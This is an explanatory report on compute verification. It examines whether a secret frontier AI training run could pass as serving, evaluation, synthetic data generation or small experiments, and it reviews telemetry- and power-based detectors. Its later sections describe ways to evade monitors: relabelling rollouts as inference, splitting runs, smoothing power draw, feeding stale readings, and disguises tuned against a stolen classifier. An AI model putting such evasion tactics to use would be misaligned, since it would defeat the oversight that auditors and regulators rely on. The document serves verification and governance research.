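# Can a secret frontier training run be passed off as serving, evaluation, synthetic data or small experiments?

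## What training, serving, evaluation and data generation each demand of the machines

Covert training is the training of an AI model while hiding the training's existence or purpose from people entitled to know about it, such as a company's own board or safety staff, an outside auditor, a regulator, or another government under a treaty. A young field, often called compute verification, studies what an outsider can learn about the work inside a data centre from its chips, power supply, network and paperwork. Much of the interest comes from government rules that assume someone can tell when a large training run is under way. In the United States, Executive Order 14110, issued in 2023 and since revoked, required developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations. The EU's AI Act attaches duties to models trained with more than 10^25.

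A company that wanted to hide a training run would not need a secret building, because it already operates large clusters and mostly uses them to work with similar models on the same hardware. Its job records could list a cluster as serving customers, scoring models on tests, generating data or running a batch of small experiments while the chips were in fact training a frontier model, one at or beyond the level of the most capable in existence. An inventory of the chips would not show which job they were doing. *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (2026) notes that the popular data-centre accelerators, Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs, do both training and inference, and that no GPU or TPU had yet been designed for language-model inference alone. Differences in how each job uses the machines might reveal the run.

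### One training step

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, used to predict which token (a word or a piece of one) comes next in a stretch of text. A training run improves the model by repeating a short routine that changes those weights, hundreds of thousands of times or more for a large model.

A training step begins with the forward pass, in which the chips run a batch of text through the model and compare its predictions with the tokens that came next. In the backward pass, they work back through the layers and compute a gradient for every weight, which gives the direction and strength of the change that would reduce the error. Each chip has seen only part of the batch, so the chips then exchange gradients and add them up. Finally, the optimizer update changes the weights, and the next batch goes through the updated model.

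The cost follows from counting. In the forward pass each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition per token, which makes 2 floating-point operations, or FLOP. The backward pass costs roughly 4, because at each layer the chips compute two products of that size: one carries the error back to the layer before, and the other gives the gradient for the layer's own weights. A whole run therefore takes about

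C ≈ 6 × N × D

operations, where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The rule leaves out some smaller terms, but analysts use it constantly, and it also works in reverse. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the resources behind AI models, estimates from parameter count and dataset size that Meta's Llama 3.1-405B took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. Dividing by 6 × 405 billion gives about 15.6 trillion tokens.

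Many large current models are mixtures of experts, which send each token through only a fraction of their parameters. For these models, N in the formula counts only the parameters a token passes through, but the memory needed depends on all the parameters.

A hypothetical model with a trillion parameters, all used for every token, would take roughly 10^26 FLOP to train on about 17 trillion tokens. At 10 million tokens per step, the run needs about 1.7 million steps of 6 × 10^19 FLOP each. If 100,000 chips each sustain 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second, a step lasts 1.5 seconds. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a similar rhythm in frontier training, with heavy computation and communication alternating about once a second. This is why a large run can leave a regular cycle in a building's power draw.

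The exchange of gradients makes the chips depend on one another. The usual operation is an all-reduce, which sums the arrays held by many devices and gives every device the result. According to *Placement Semantics for Distributed Deep Learning* (2026), each of k devices in a ring must send and receive 2 × (k − 1)/k times the size of the array, which approaches twice its size for large k. In the illustrative run, suppose the model is spread over 1,000 chips and 100 such groups work in parallel on different text. With 2-byte gradients, every chip holds 2 GB of them and sends and receives almost 4 GB at every step, or more than 2.5 GB a second averaged over the run. A group that fell behind would hold up the other 99. Low-communication training, in which groups of chips exchange updates rarely or in compressed form, loosens these requirements.

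### One request from a user

Inference means running a model with fixed weights to produce output, and serving is inference for users. Inference has no backward pass, gradient or weight update, so it takes about 2 FLOP per parameter per token, a third of what training takes. Each request has two phases, which load a chip very differently.

During prefill, the machine processes the user's prompt. All the tokens are available at once, so it can process them in parallel, in large matrix multiplications that keep the arithmetic units busy. During decode, it generates the answer one token at a time, because each new token depends on those before it. The machine stores intermediate results for the text so far in the key-value cache so that it doesn't have to recompute them for each new token.

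*AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, explains the difference through arithmetic intensity, the number of operations a chip performs for each byte it fetches from memory:

I = FLOPs / bytes accessed, with a critical value I_crit = P_peak / B.

Here P_peak is the chip's top arithmetic speed and B is its memory bandwidth. When intensity is below the critical value, memory bandwidth limits the chip's speed. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip since 2022, can perform about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second and fetch about 3.35 trillion bytes a second, so its critical value is near 300. Decoding a single conversation takes 2 FLOP for each 2-byte weight fetched, an intensity of 1, so the arithmetic units are idle nearly all the time.

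Operators get around this by decoding many conversations together, so that one fetch of the weights serves them all. With a few hundred conversations in a batch, the large matrix layers can reach the critical value. Attention stays below that value because each conversation has its own cache to read. The survey concludes that attention during decode is limited by memory bandwidth whatever the batch size.

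The cache takes a good deal of room. *RAPID-Serve* (2026) gives its size per request as

2 × L × S × H × D × E bytes,

that is, a key and a value (hence the 2) for each of L layers, S tokens and H attention heads, with D numbers per head and E bytes per number (D here has nothing to do with the D for training tokens above). *PipeMax* (2026), which deals with inference in bulk, works out a case: 512 sequences of 1,024 tokens on Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, need about 133 GB of cache. The weights themselves take 64 GB at 2 bytes each. Per token the cache comes to about a quarter of a megabyte.

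Serving can look more like training than is commonly assumed. *Challenges and Research Directions* points out that prefill closely resembles training, since both process whole sequences at once and both are often limited by arithmetic speed. Many operators now run prefill and decode on separate machines, so a pool of servers running only prefill under constant load resembles a training cluster much more closely than a chatbot's hardware did when the same chips handled both stages.

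Splitting the phases also creates traffic, because the cache must move from the prefill machines to the decode machines. *NetKV* (2026) reviews several systems built this way, including the platform behind Moonshot AI's chatbot Kimi, and identifies this transfer as their main overhead. At a quarter of a megabyte per token, a 30,000-token prompt produces about 7.6 GB of cache, nearly twice what a chip in the illustrative training run sends in a step. The pattern of traffic therefore distinguishes serving from training better than volume alone. A cache moves from one machine to another when a request needs it, while gradients circulate among all the chips in a run, in equal amounts, on every step.

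### What each job keeps in memory

Training needs far more memory per parameter than inference does. The standard accounting comes from *ZeRO* (2019), a paper on fitting very large models into the memory of many chips. It assumes mixed-precision training, which does most arithmetic in 16-bit numbers and keeps some quantities in 32-bit, and the optimizer Adam, which remembers a running average of each gradient and another of its square. Per parameter that makes:

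- 2 bytes for the 16-bit weight
- 2 bytes for its gradient
- 12 bytes for the optimizer: a 32-bit copy of the weight and the two averages, at 4 bytes each

Training needs 16 bytes per parameter, and *Placement Semantics* still uses the same convention in 2026. Serving needs 2 bytes per parameter for 16-bit weights or 1 byte for 8-bit weights. A trillion-parameter model therefore needs about 16 TB in training, plus activations (intermediate results that the backward pass will need), and 1 to 2 TB in serving, plus the cache.

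Sixteen bytes per parameter is only a convention. *BAdam* (2024) counts about 18, because its gradients are in 32-bit form. *M+Adam* (2026) describes an optimizer designed for low-precision training that needs only 9 or 10, including the gradient. For the trillion-parameter model, that would be 9 or 10 TB, which is still several times the size of the weights in service, but a detector set to look for a ratio of eight or sixteen would be looking for the wrong ratio.

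The gap also depends on how much of the model a company is training. Full fine-tuning updates all the weights of an existing model, usually on a much smaller dataset, so it needs the full training state. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added alongside them, so gradients and optimizer state cover only a tiny share of the parameters. Hardware makers use it as a standard test, and Hardwareluxx's *MLPerf Training v6.1* reports entries that ran LoRA on a 70-billion-parameter model with eight accelerators each. A small LoRA job uses close to the same amount of memory as inference, but nobody would train a frontier model from scratch this way.

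The 16 TB of training state belongs to one copy of the model, while a monitoring tool reads one chip. In the illustrative run, 1,000 chips share each copy, so each holds 16 GB of training state, well within an H100's 80 GB. A serving system might spread 2 TB of weights over 64 H100s, at about 31 GB each, and then fill most of the remaining memory with cache, since *PipeMax* finds that memory limits decode throughput. Each serving chip would then hold more data in weights alone than each training chip holds in weights, gradients and optimizer state together. The amount of memory in use on a chip is therefore weak evidence of its workload unless one also knows what the memory contains and how many chips share the model copy.

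### The size of a frontier run

To hide the illustrative training run of 10^26 FLOP, a company would have to hide about 2.9 million GPU-days of work, or 100,000 H100s running for 29 days. This assumes that each chip sustains 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second, about 40 percent of its 16-bit peak. Construction Physics' *How Much Computing Power is in a Data Center?*, drawing on Epoch AI's data, puts a typical AI data centre at around 100,000 H100 equivalents, so the run would occupy a whole site of that size for about a month.

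The estimate depends on the assumed efficiency. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) estimates that a run of 10^26 operations would need around 60,000 H100s for 90 days. That is 5.4 million GPU-days, almost twice the figure above, and it implies that each chip sustains only about 2.1 × 10^14 FLOP per second. A factor of two in either direction is normal in estimates of this kind.

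A run of 10^26 FLOP is also no longer at the frontier. By Epoch AI's count, the first model above that figure was xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, and the trend at the time of the count implied around 30 such models by the start of 2027. The largest run in Epoch AI's summary of its findings is Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. At the same rate per chip, that run would take about 14.5 million GPU-days, or 100,000 H100s for nearly five months. Epoch AI also finds that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90 percent interval of four to six. If that growth continued after Grok 4's release in July 2025, the largest runs of late 2026 would be above 10^27 FLOP.

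That last figure is an extrapolation, and even the estimates for individual models are uncertain. Developers often withhold the parameter counts and hardware details needed to calculate training compute directly, in which case Epoch AI infers it from benchmark scores. When Epoch AI tested this method on models whose compute it knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Its estimate of 4.6 × 10^26 for Grok-3 is among its more precise, but it labels its estimate of 1.5 × 10^26 for Claude Opus 4 "speculative".

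### The four cover stories side by side

An evaluation sweep is a batch of inference jobs that score one or more models on many tests. Synthetic data generation is inference whose output the company keeps as possible training material. Both use the same two phases as serving, but no user is waiting, so the operator can queue the work, fill large batches and keep the chips evenly loaded. Most small experiments, by contrast, are themselves training runs, on smaller models or for less time. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* quotes an analyst who says the large companies use a lot of compute on experiments to find out which training recipes work, and a researcher at Anthropic who calls such tests essential before a long and costly run.

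The table compares a frontier training run with serving, evaluation, synthetic data generation and small experiments. The chip counts and durations are rough orders of magnitude, since companies seldom publish the size of their evaluation or data generation jobs. Entries that depend on model size are based on a model with a trillion parameters and chips with 80 GB of memory.

| | Frontier training run | Customer serving | Evaluation sweep | Synthetic data generation | Small experiments |
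|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Chips per job** | Tens of thousands or more, working as one | Tens per copy of the model; many copies | Tens per copy; as many copies as are free | Tens per copy; often many copies | A handful to thousands |
| **Duration** | Weeks to months | Continuous; each request takes seconds to minutes | Hours to days | Days to weeks | Hours to weeks |
| **Memory held** | About 16 TB per copy, plus activations | 1 to 2 TB per copy, plus cache | As for serving | As for serving, with large caches | About 16 bytes per parameter, on smaller models |
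| **Traffic between chips** | Gradients among all chips at every step | Heavy within a copy and from prefill to decode; little between copies | As for serving | As for serving | Gradients within each job; none between jobs |
| **Power pattern** | Regular cycle, about once a second | Irregular, follows demand | Steadier; can look periodic | Steadier; can look periodic | Weaker cycles, each with its own rhythm |
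| **Written to storage** | Checkpoints with weights and optimizer state | Logs and saved caches | Scores and transcripts | Large volumes of text | Small checkpoints and measurements |

Some of these contrasts are more reliable than others. In 2024 Heim and colleagues expected frontier training to stand out by its tens of thousands of accelerators, fairly constant chip use, distinctive communication and limited contact with the internet. They expected inference to be typically more variable, which is a reasonable description of a chatbot whose load rises and falls with its users but fits bulk inference less well. Kimpson and colleagues warn that large-scale evaluation, or a pool of servers dedicated to prefill, repeats the same synchronised computations and transfers and may show a cycle like that of training. Their study uses simulated power traces, not measurements from a working data centre,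 but the mechanism is plausible, and it makes evaluation and data generation better cover than live serving.

A training run has to save its state to storage from time to time so that it can resume after a failure. The 32-bit weights and Adam's two averages take 12 bytes per parameter, so a full checkpoint of the trillion-parameter model would take about 12 TB. Serving doesn't need to save optimizer state, but it does write to disk. *DualPath* (2026) notes that systems often keep the caches of long conversations in shared storage for later turns. Both workloads may therefore write a lot of data, so periodic writes of the same very large size are more suggestive of training than a high total is.

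Inference also produces text. At 2 FLOP per parameter per token, the trillion-parameter model could read and write about 50 trillion tokens with 10^26 FLOP. If a company's records attributed that much computation to data generation, someone could reasonably ask to see the data. The number of tokens is harder to estimate from GPU-days, because decode makes poor use of a chip's arithmetic and the same month of chip time would yield fewer tokens. How many fewer depends on the batch size, the length of the texts and the share of prefill, which the company knows but an outsider may not.

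Training changes a model's weights and inference does not, however the work is scheduled. Heim and colleagues listed the modification of weights in memory among the signs an observer might look for and judged it difficult to avoid, but noted that nobody could yet collect this evidence. Even this sign needs interpreting, because in reinforcement learning a model generates attempts at a task and then learns from them, so inference and weight updates alternate within one job. Nor does the sign help against the fourth cover story, small experiments, because these change weights too. In that case the company disguises the size and purpose of the work, but its records already show training, so detecting training reveals nothing new.

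### Where training is banned, and where it is routine

Most proposals for detecting hidden runs come from work on international agreements. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) consider how states that have agreed to limit training compute could check that known data centres comply. In one of their more promising options, inspectors would let, say, 128 chips communicate quickly with one another but physically restrict their links to everything else, leaving enough capacity for the tokens of a text service but too little for gradients. A few kilobytes a second will carry a thousand tokens, while the illustrative run needs more than 2.5 GB a second at every chip. The plan makes sense at a site that should not be training large models, but it would stop legitimate work at a company whose business is training them.

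In the strictest case all training is forbidden, and any reliable sign of it is evidence of a breach. Real tests usually include some permitted training. The compliant data centre in Kimpson and colleagues' simulations gives 90 percent of its peak AI power to inference and divides the rest among four small training runs and four fine-tuning jobs. Their detector tests whether a large run has replaced the inference, which is possible because the permitted training adds only a faint background signal. They acknowledge that where a facility may fine-tune, or train below a threshold, their method would detect those jobs too. They add that a further measurement would be needed to attribute a signal to a particular run and judge its size.

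Permitted training is routine at a frontier company. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) covers five of the largest developers, and each divides its computing capacity between research, training and inference. On an ordinary day, a company may be running one or more large declared runs, many experiments and a good deal of fine-tuning. Even a perfect training detector would therefore raise correct alarms every day without helping anyone find an undeclared run. An auditor needs to know whether each training job has been declared, and whether its size and purpose match the declaration.

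Heim and colleagues wanted cloud providers to check on their customers, since a provider already knows how many chips a customer has and for how long. They recognised that this arrangement is weaker when a developer owns its data centres, because the developer then keeps the records of its own activity, and they suggested whistleblower schemes and direct inspections for such cases. They also proposed "compute accounting", which estimates all the computation a customer has used and so puts an upper limit on the size of any single job.

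At a frontier company that limit can be very generous. According to Hardwareluxx, xAI's Colossus 2 site has 110,000 GB200 and 440,000 GB300 accelerators, both newer and faster than the H100. Three months at the site would provide 49.5 million chip-days. Even if each chip managed only the rate assumed for the illustrative run, a run of 10^26 FLOP would use a little under 6 percent of them, so accounts with a 10 percent error could not rule it out.

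## Three views on whether training can pass as other work

Researchers disagree about whether a large training run could pass as serving, evaluation or another ordinary job. Some think that training at this scale leaves physical traces that an operator can remove only by wasting a great deal of computation. Others think that an operator could imitate permitted work with an overhead it would readily accept, and that the distinction between training and inference is becoming too vague to enforce. A third group would make the operator account for everything its chips do instead of trying to detect training. Almost all of this work deals with cloud customers or rival governments, so the arguments need some adjustment for a company whose own staff keep the records.

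### Disguise wastes computation

Heim and colleagues relied on an early version of this argument in 2024 when they listed signs of training, from the number of accelerators to the pattern of traffic between them, which they expected to reflect how the developer had divided up the work. In six interviews, cloud providers of various sizes told them that they often already collect this kind of information to tune their services. Billing data, which give the number of chips and the hours of use, are very hard or impossible for a customer to alter. A customer can change how its jobs use power, memory and the network, but Heim and colleagues expected this to make the work less efficient. Because a single run costs tens of millions of dollars, they thought the lost efficiency might make many disguises too expensive.

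The number of chips has become a weaker sign of training since then, at least at the largest developers. A company with half a million chips may well use tens of thousands of them for serving alone.

Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, give the argument a physical basis. Telemetry here means the data a chip reports about itself, such as power draw, temperature and memory use. Training a model on a given amount of text uses about three times as much energy as running it on the same text, because training requires a backward pass. A developer can spread that energy use over time or do less training, but it can't update the weights without using the energy.

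This constraint is weaker than it sounds, because it compares training and inference on equal amounts of text. A power reading doesn't show how many tokens a chip has processed, and inference on three times as many tokens would use roughly as much energy as training. An observer therefore needs either a reliable token count or other signs of training. Rahman and Tajdari look for such signs in nine standard readings from Nvidia's chips. They sample the readings once a second and feed them to a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples how to sort jobs.

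They conclude that the contest structurally favours the defender, who can add examples of each disguise it discovers to the classifier's training data. A monitor that also measured network traffic, or the power draw of a whole rack, would force the operator to fake several kinds of evidence at once. The operator could still mix training with a lot of other work or leave chips idle much of the time, but they regard both as uneconomic for a frontier run.

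The conclusion holds only if nobody has tampered with the readings. A cloud tenant controls only its own programs, but a company that operates its own hardware controls all the software on the machines, so its engineers could falsify the readings. For that case, Rahman and Tajdari require protection in the hardware: the readings must come from a source the operator can't alter, carry a signature that proves their origin, and go to monitoring software the operator can't replace. Current chips have some of the necessary features. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a survey of monitoring proposals, Nvidia's H100 verifies its own firmware at startup, but Nvidia designed such features for customers sharing a cloud, and they don't protect the chip from someone with physical access.

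Kimpson and colleagues avoid the problem by measuring power with a meter that belongs to the verifier, meaning whoever checks on the machines without relying on the operator's word. They accept that an operator could in principle always break up the regular cycle of a training run, and ask what it would have to pay. One cost is lost speed, which they express as

c = r_honest / r − 1,

where r_honest is the number of tokens per second in an undisguised run and r is the number in the disguised one. A run at half speed has a c of 1 and takes twice as long. The other cost is lost learning: a disguise may keep the chips just as busy but make the training less effective, so that the model needs more text to reach the same quality. Kimpson and colleagues argue that any distortion of the training schedule carries at least one of these costs. They do acknowledge a way round, which is equipment that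 smooths the site's power draw. It costs money but doesn't slow the training.

How much extra computing a company would accept depends on how badly it wants to keep a run secret. A highly motivated company might accept doubling the computing capacity needed for the illustrative run of 10^26 FLOP, which would raise the run's share of three months' capacity at a site like Colossus 2 from just under 6 percent to just under 12.

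### The signals and the labels are too loose

Scher and Thiergart doubt that the overhead of disguising training would deter governments trying to evade a treaty. They think such a government could easily fool many detection methods based on power draw, network use or arithmetic precision. Their example is training that runs 20 percent slower to look like inference. If that means a fifth fewer tokens per second, c is 0.25 and the illustrative run takes 36 days instead of 29, a delay that a large company could also tolerate. But the 20 percent is only an example, so we can't use it to estimate the actual overhead of a convincing disguise.

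*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*, a 2024 survey, lists as unsolved the problem of classifying computing jobs when a customer tries to mislead the classifier. The customer might add noise to its use of the machines, or split the work among several accounts, providers or clusters. Even without deception, a classifier trained on past jobs may mislabel new ones, because hardware, software and training algorithms keep changing. A frontier developer has a further advantage because it knows its next training method before outsiders do.

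Heim and colleagues thought even a 5 percent error rate might be too high when a false alarm can mean reporting an innocent customer to a regulator.

Better measurements would not settle what counts as training. Reinforcement learning is already hard to classify because it mixes inference with weight updates. According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons from this kind of training, most of the running time is spent generating attempts, known as rollouts, and much less is spent updating the weights. If separate machines generate the rollouts, a company could record their work as inference, which would accurately describe what each of those machines was doing.

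A company could stretch the word "inference" further without anyone telling an outright lie. It might start by recording rollouts as inference because they involve no weight updates, then record the scoring of rollouts the same way. Later it might include a job that generates text, scores it and occasionally updates the model, on the grounds that most of the computation is still generation. It would then be recording a training job as inference, though each step looked like a small change.

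*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* makes this argument more cautiously. Classifiers can separate training from inference only while the two use the machines differently, and that difference may shrink. The survey also describes four ways around a legal limit on training compute, drawn from work by Pistillo and Villalobos. A developer can fine-tune an existing model, transfer a larger model's abilities to a smaller one (distillation), enlarge a model after its first round of training, or use more computation for each answer. Distillation fits the synthetic data cover story well because the larger model's part in it may appear in the records as data generation.

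Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, objects to the focus on training. Existing rules are based on training compute and regulate the trained model, but developers increasingly add capability after training, by giving a model more computation for each answer or software that lets it act over many steps. Someone who wants to hide a gain in capability may therefore not need a hidden training run.

These arguments are weaker for a run that trains a large model from scratch. Such a run updates the weights at every step for weeks or months, which no ordinary meaning of inference covers. The vagueness matters mainly later, when developers use reinforcement learning and generated data to improve a model they have already trained.

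### Account for everything the chips do

Scher and Thiergart suggest a way to make it harder to disguise a job's power readings. An inspector would review the code while an approved job ran, record the chip's power draw, and later check only that the readings stayed close to the recording. The inspector would then compare the work with what the operator had declared, and wouldn't need to know what training looks like in general.

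Shavit laid the groundwork for this approach in a 2023 paper on monitoring compute to verify compliance with rules on large training runs. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes a scheme in which firmware on each chip would periodically save a snapshot of the model's weights and compute a hash of it, a short string that would no longer match if anyone altered the snapshot. Inspectors would check that the logs from a sample of chips fitted the developer's account of its training. To protect the developer's secrets, the checks would run on a neutral cluster that both sides trusted. The scheme builds on a method by Jia and colleagues, in which a developer keeps snapshots and a record of the data so that someone else can re-run parts of the training. Shavit left the design of provably secure and efficient protocols to future work.

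Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, extend the idea from training to all large-scale use of AI chips, by which they mean thousands of chips for several months. They divide the task into four goals, two for the work that an operator declares and two for work it might leave out:

- The operator produced its models and their outputs in the way it claims.
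- The declared models, data and code have the properties that the rules require, such as an acceptable result on a safety test.
- The declarations cover all the computing in known AI data centres.
- Nobody has a hidden data centre, or a large scattered collection of chips, that could serve to break the rules.

A company could hide a training run in a known cluster. It could falsely declare the run as serving or evaluation, or make its declarations incomplete by omitting the run and showing the chips as idle. Searching for hidden data centres therefore matters less here than it would under a treaty.

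This approach is attractive because it doesn't depend on recognising training. A training run that used a new algorithm or an unfamiliar disguise would still have to match the job the company had declared. What the company calls inference also matters less if it has to identify the model, data and code behind each job. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) applies the same principle to the electric current a GPU draws.

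The accounts do have to be nearly complete. In the Colossus 2 example, the company would have to account for more than 94 percent of its chip-days to rule out the hidden run, and for more still if its chips ran faster than the example assumes. Inspectors could test the accounts without checking every job. If they picked 50 chip-days at random and could tell whether each record was true, their chance of picking at least one from the hidden run would be

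1 − (1 − 0.059)^50 ≈ 0.95.

The hard part is telling whether a record is true. The problems that Baker and colleagues consider unsolved include how to detect code and data designed to pass a partial re-run, and how to estimate the computing that a declared job should need. Without a good estimate, a company could overstate how much computing a legitimate job needs and use the difference for something else.

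Scher and Thiergart point out that re-running work also requires giving access to code, which a government might guard as closely as the location of its nuclear weapons. This is less of a problem inside a company, where safety staff may already be able to see the code, but it becomes a problem again when an outside auditor is involved.

Baker and colleagues would draw on six sources of evidence: security features in chips, devices that intercept traffic between chips, external sensors such as power meters, whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence agencies. They think operators could probably get round the technical measures until research has made substantial progress. Whistleblower programmes and interviews need little new technology, but their value depends on how many people know about the run and how loyal those people are.

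### Where the disagreements lie

Several researchers have contributed to more than one of these positions. Heim co-wrote both the Baker and colleagues report on accounting for all work and the 2024 list of signs that give training away. Heim and colleagues had already named deliberate evasion as an open problem in 2024, and suggested that customers declare their jobs and a classifier check the declarations. Baker also co-wrote the power study by Kimpson and colleagues. Scher and Thiergart have doubts about recognising training from power draw but see promise in limiting the network links between groups of chips.

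Rahman and Tajdari think a chip's own readings stay informative even when the operator wants to mislead, provided the hardware protects those readings, but Scher and Thiergart expect a well-funded operator to make one kind of work resemble another. A power meter outside the operator's control removes the need to trust the chip. But it gives only one reading for everything behind it, and it is unclear how much that reading can reveal about the kind of work, not just the amount.

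The argument that disguise is costly also depends on a frontier run having to be one closely connected job. If training can work with slow links between groups of chips, its traffic will stand out less and limits on network speed will be much less useful. A developer might also divide a run into many smaller jobs. Heim and colleagues compare this to structuring, which means splitting a large bank transaction into small ones to avoid an automatic report, and they expect it to be easier to spot when a single provider can see all the jobs. At a company that runs many genuine experiments, seeing all the jobs may not be enough to show that some of them are parts of one run.

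The boundary between training and inference matters most for rules that limit one and allow the other. Full accounting makes the boundary less important but relies more on declarations. Someone has to check those against evidence that the operator doesn't control, but inside a company, the people who write the job records may also run the monitoring systems.

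## Can a chip's own readings reveal disguised training?

Operators use a GPU's telemetry to find faults and idle chips, but it also carries information about the kind of job the chip is running. Two studies from 2026 tested whether a detector could still recognise disguised training. One used the chip's own readings, and the other used a probe clamped around its power cables.

Computer scientists were identifying jobs from such readings before anyone proposed using them to police AI. In *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2022) aimed to help computing centres match jobs to suitable hardware. They recorded 3,430 training jobs on an MIT cluster and used one-minute stretches of seven GPU readings to test whether several kinds of classifier could identify which of 26 types of neural network was being trained. The best classifier was right 93 percent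 of the time when the minute came from the middle of a job. None did better than about 83 percent on the first minute, possibly because many jobs begin by loading data in similar ways. All the jobs were undisguised training, so the results don't show whether the readings can distinguish training from inference.

### Nine counters, once a second

Rahman and Tajdari addressed that problem using nine counters from NVML, Nvidia's standard management library. The counters measure how busy the processor and memory are, the amount of memory in use, power, temperature, two clock speeds, and traffic in each direction over PCIe, the link between a GPU and the rest of its server. Collecting these readings once a second doesn't measurably slow the job, and the readings contain no weights or training data. Rahman and Tajdari also cite a profiler-based monitoring method, built on Nvidia's detailed profiler,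 that adds at least 1,200 percent to a job's running time.

They collected 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, from a laptop's RTX 4050 to the B200, a recent data-centre chip. Of these, 867 were training runs, 421 of them disguised. Another 352 were inference, mostly with language models. The remaining 185 were either work outside AI, such as scientific computing, cryptocurrency mining and video rendering, or idle chips.

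Their software cut each recording into overlapping 30-second windows and reduced each window to 166 numbers, such as the average of a reading, its spread, and how closely it repeated itself a few seconds later. A random forest then classified each window by combining the votes of 400 decision trees, each of which put the window through a series of yes-or-no tests.

Over the whole corpus, the classifier labeled 98.2 percent of windows correctly. It caught 98.9 percent of the training windows and wrongly flagged 3.06 percent of the others, which could mean thousands of falsely flagged chips at any moment in a large fleet. The classifier was never tested on windows from a run it had trained on, but it could train on other runs with the same disguise. The 98.2 percent therefore covers ordinary jobs and disguises for which the classifier already had examples.

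Classifiers remained accurate on unfamiliar GPU models as long as their training data were varied. When Rahman and Tajdari trained a classifier on recordings from eight GPU models and tested it on the ninth, its accuracy on undisguised work was at least 99 percent every time. A classifier trained on a single consumer GPU was much less accurate on data-centre chips, often below 50 percent. A verifier would therefore need recordings from a range of machines, but not necessarily from the exact model being inspected.

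### What gives training away

The average load on a chip isn't enough to identify training. Rahman and Tajdari tried 286 configurations of inference and other forward-only work on an H100 and found that 101 of them (35 percent) had an arithmetic intensity (operations per byte fetched) within the range for training. Prefill matched training almost exactly in some configurations.

The classifier uses changes over time. Power rises and falls with each training step, and memory use tends to climb at the start of a job and then level off. Power and memory use also vary together in characteristic ways, and the total energy used over a window helps too. For practical use, Rahman and Tajdari propose two stages, the first to separate AI from other work and the second to separate training from inference. They remove absolute levels of power, memory use and clock speed from the second stage, because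 a classifier could otherwise learn the usual power draw of one model on one chip and fail on other models or chips.

No single reading is enough to identify training. A linear classifier, which gives each number a fixed weight and adds up the results, reached 89.8 percent accuracy. That was more than eight points below the random forest, which can account for combinations of numbers. Window length mattered much less, and five seconds gave nearly the same accuracy as thirty.

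Disguising a job can also leave traces outside the GPU. Rahman and Tajdari plugged a desktop computer into a power meter and ran 49 jobs on it. For ordinary jobs, the meter reading rose by 0.97 watts for every watt the GPU reported, so the GPU's power reading was fairly accurate. Ordinary AI and scientific jobs drew about 68 to 80 watts on top of the GPU's share, but some disguises drew 180 to 230 watts because they kept the main processor busy. The GPU's counters did not show this extra power. A rack meter might detect it, though an extra hundred watts would be a much smaller part of the total in a server with eight large GPUs.

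### When the disguise is new

Rahman and Tajdari then ran five rounds of tests. In each round, they designed disguises to exploit the current classifier's weaknesses, measured how often it still recognised training, and retrained it with the new examples. By the end they had 20 families of disguise.

After retraining, the classifier had a 100 percent detection rate on the disguises it had trained on. That is a poor guide to how it would do against a real company, which would hardly supply examples of its disguise in advance. So the study also left each family out of the training data in turn and tested the classifier on it. This held-out test is the closest either study comes to the situation a verifier would face. The table gives the range of detection rates within each round.

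| Round and type of disguise | Detector trained on ordinary work only | Detector trained on other disguises |
|---|---|---|
| **1. Changing how busy the chip looks** | 6–96% | 59–100% |
| **2. Using less memory or imitating other work** | 0–91% | 80–100% |
| **3. Presenting training as inference** | 52–60% | 87–100% |
| **4. Combined disguises on one GPU** | 19–100% | 98–100% |
| **4. Disguises across several GPUs** | 72–100% | 99.6–100% |
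| **5. Attacker knows the classifier** | Not tested | 43–87% |

Training a detector on some disguises clearly helps it catch others. In the second round, a detector trained only on ordinary work missed one disguise completely, while a detector trained on all the disguises except the one being tested caught at least 80 percent of each. Across the 18 families of disguise whose designer had no inside knowledge of the classifier, the detection rate for a family left out of training averaged 95.2 percent. Including the two fifth-round families lowers the average to 92.2 percent.

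An average over families still overstates how well the detector would do in practice, because it counts every disguise equally and someone hiding a run would pick the one that worked best. Five of the 20 families had detection rates below 90 percent. The classifier caught one fairly simple first-round disguise about 59 percent of the time when that disguise was new to it. The hardest family to detect combined knowledge of the classifier with LoRA, which trains only small added matrices, and the classifier caught it 42.6 percent of the time.

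The held-out tests were also not entirely blind. Rahman and Tajdari added the energy measurements in response to the third round of disguises and some of the memory measurements in response to the fifth. When they later left one of those disguises out of the training data, the classifier still had measurements chosen with it in mind. They designed all the disguises themselves, using the standard tools of PyTorch, a popular AI programming framework. They did not test an attacker who writes low-level GPU code, as engineers at frontier companies routinely do.

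The paper describes the fifth round as a disaster scenario, in which a developer has infiltrated the regulator and stolen its classifier. Such access is much less far-fetched when a run is hidden inside a company. If the company's own staff operate the monitoring, the people hiding the run may be able to read the classifier's code and test disguises against it. In that setting, I would therefore give the fifth-round results more weight than the 95.2 percent average.

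A real run would also last for weeks, which gives a detector many chances to catch it. If a disguised job set off the alarm in 43 percent of its windows and an ordinary job in 3 percent, an hour of readings would contain about 52 alarms for the disguised job and 4 for the ordinary one, an obvious difference. But this assumes that false alarms are spread evenly across all permitted work. If the classifier regularly mistakes some legitimate job, such as a busy prefill server, for training, that job will also set off alarms hour after hour.

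### Who controls the readings

All these results depend on the readings being genuine. An operator that controls the machine's software could falsify them, for instance by running a training job while sending the monitor old readings from real inference. A better classifier would not help, because the false readings may look exactly like those from permitted work.

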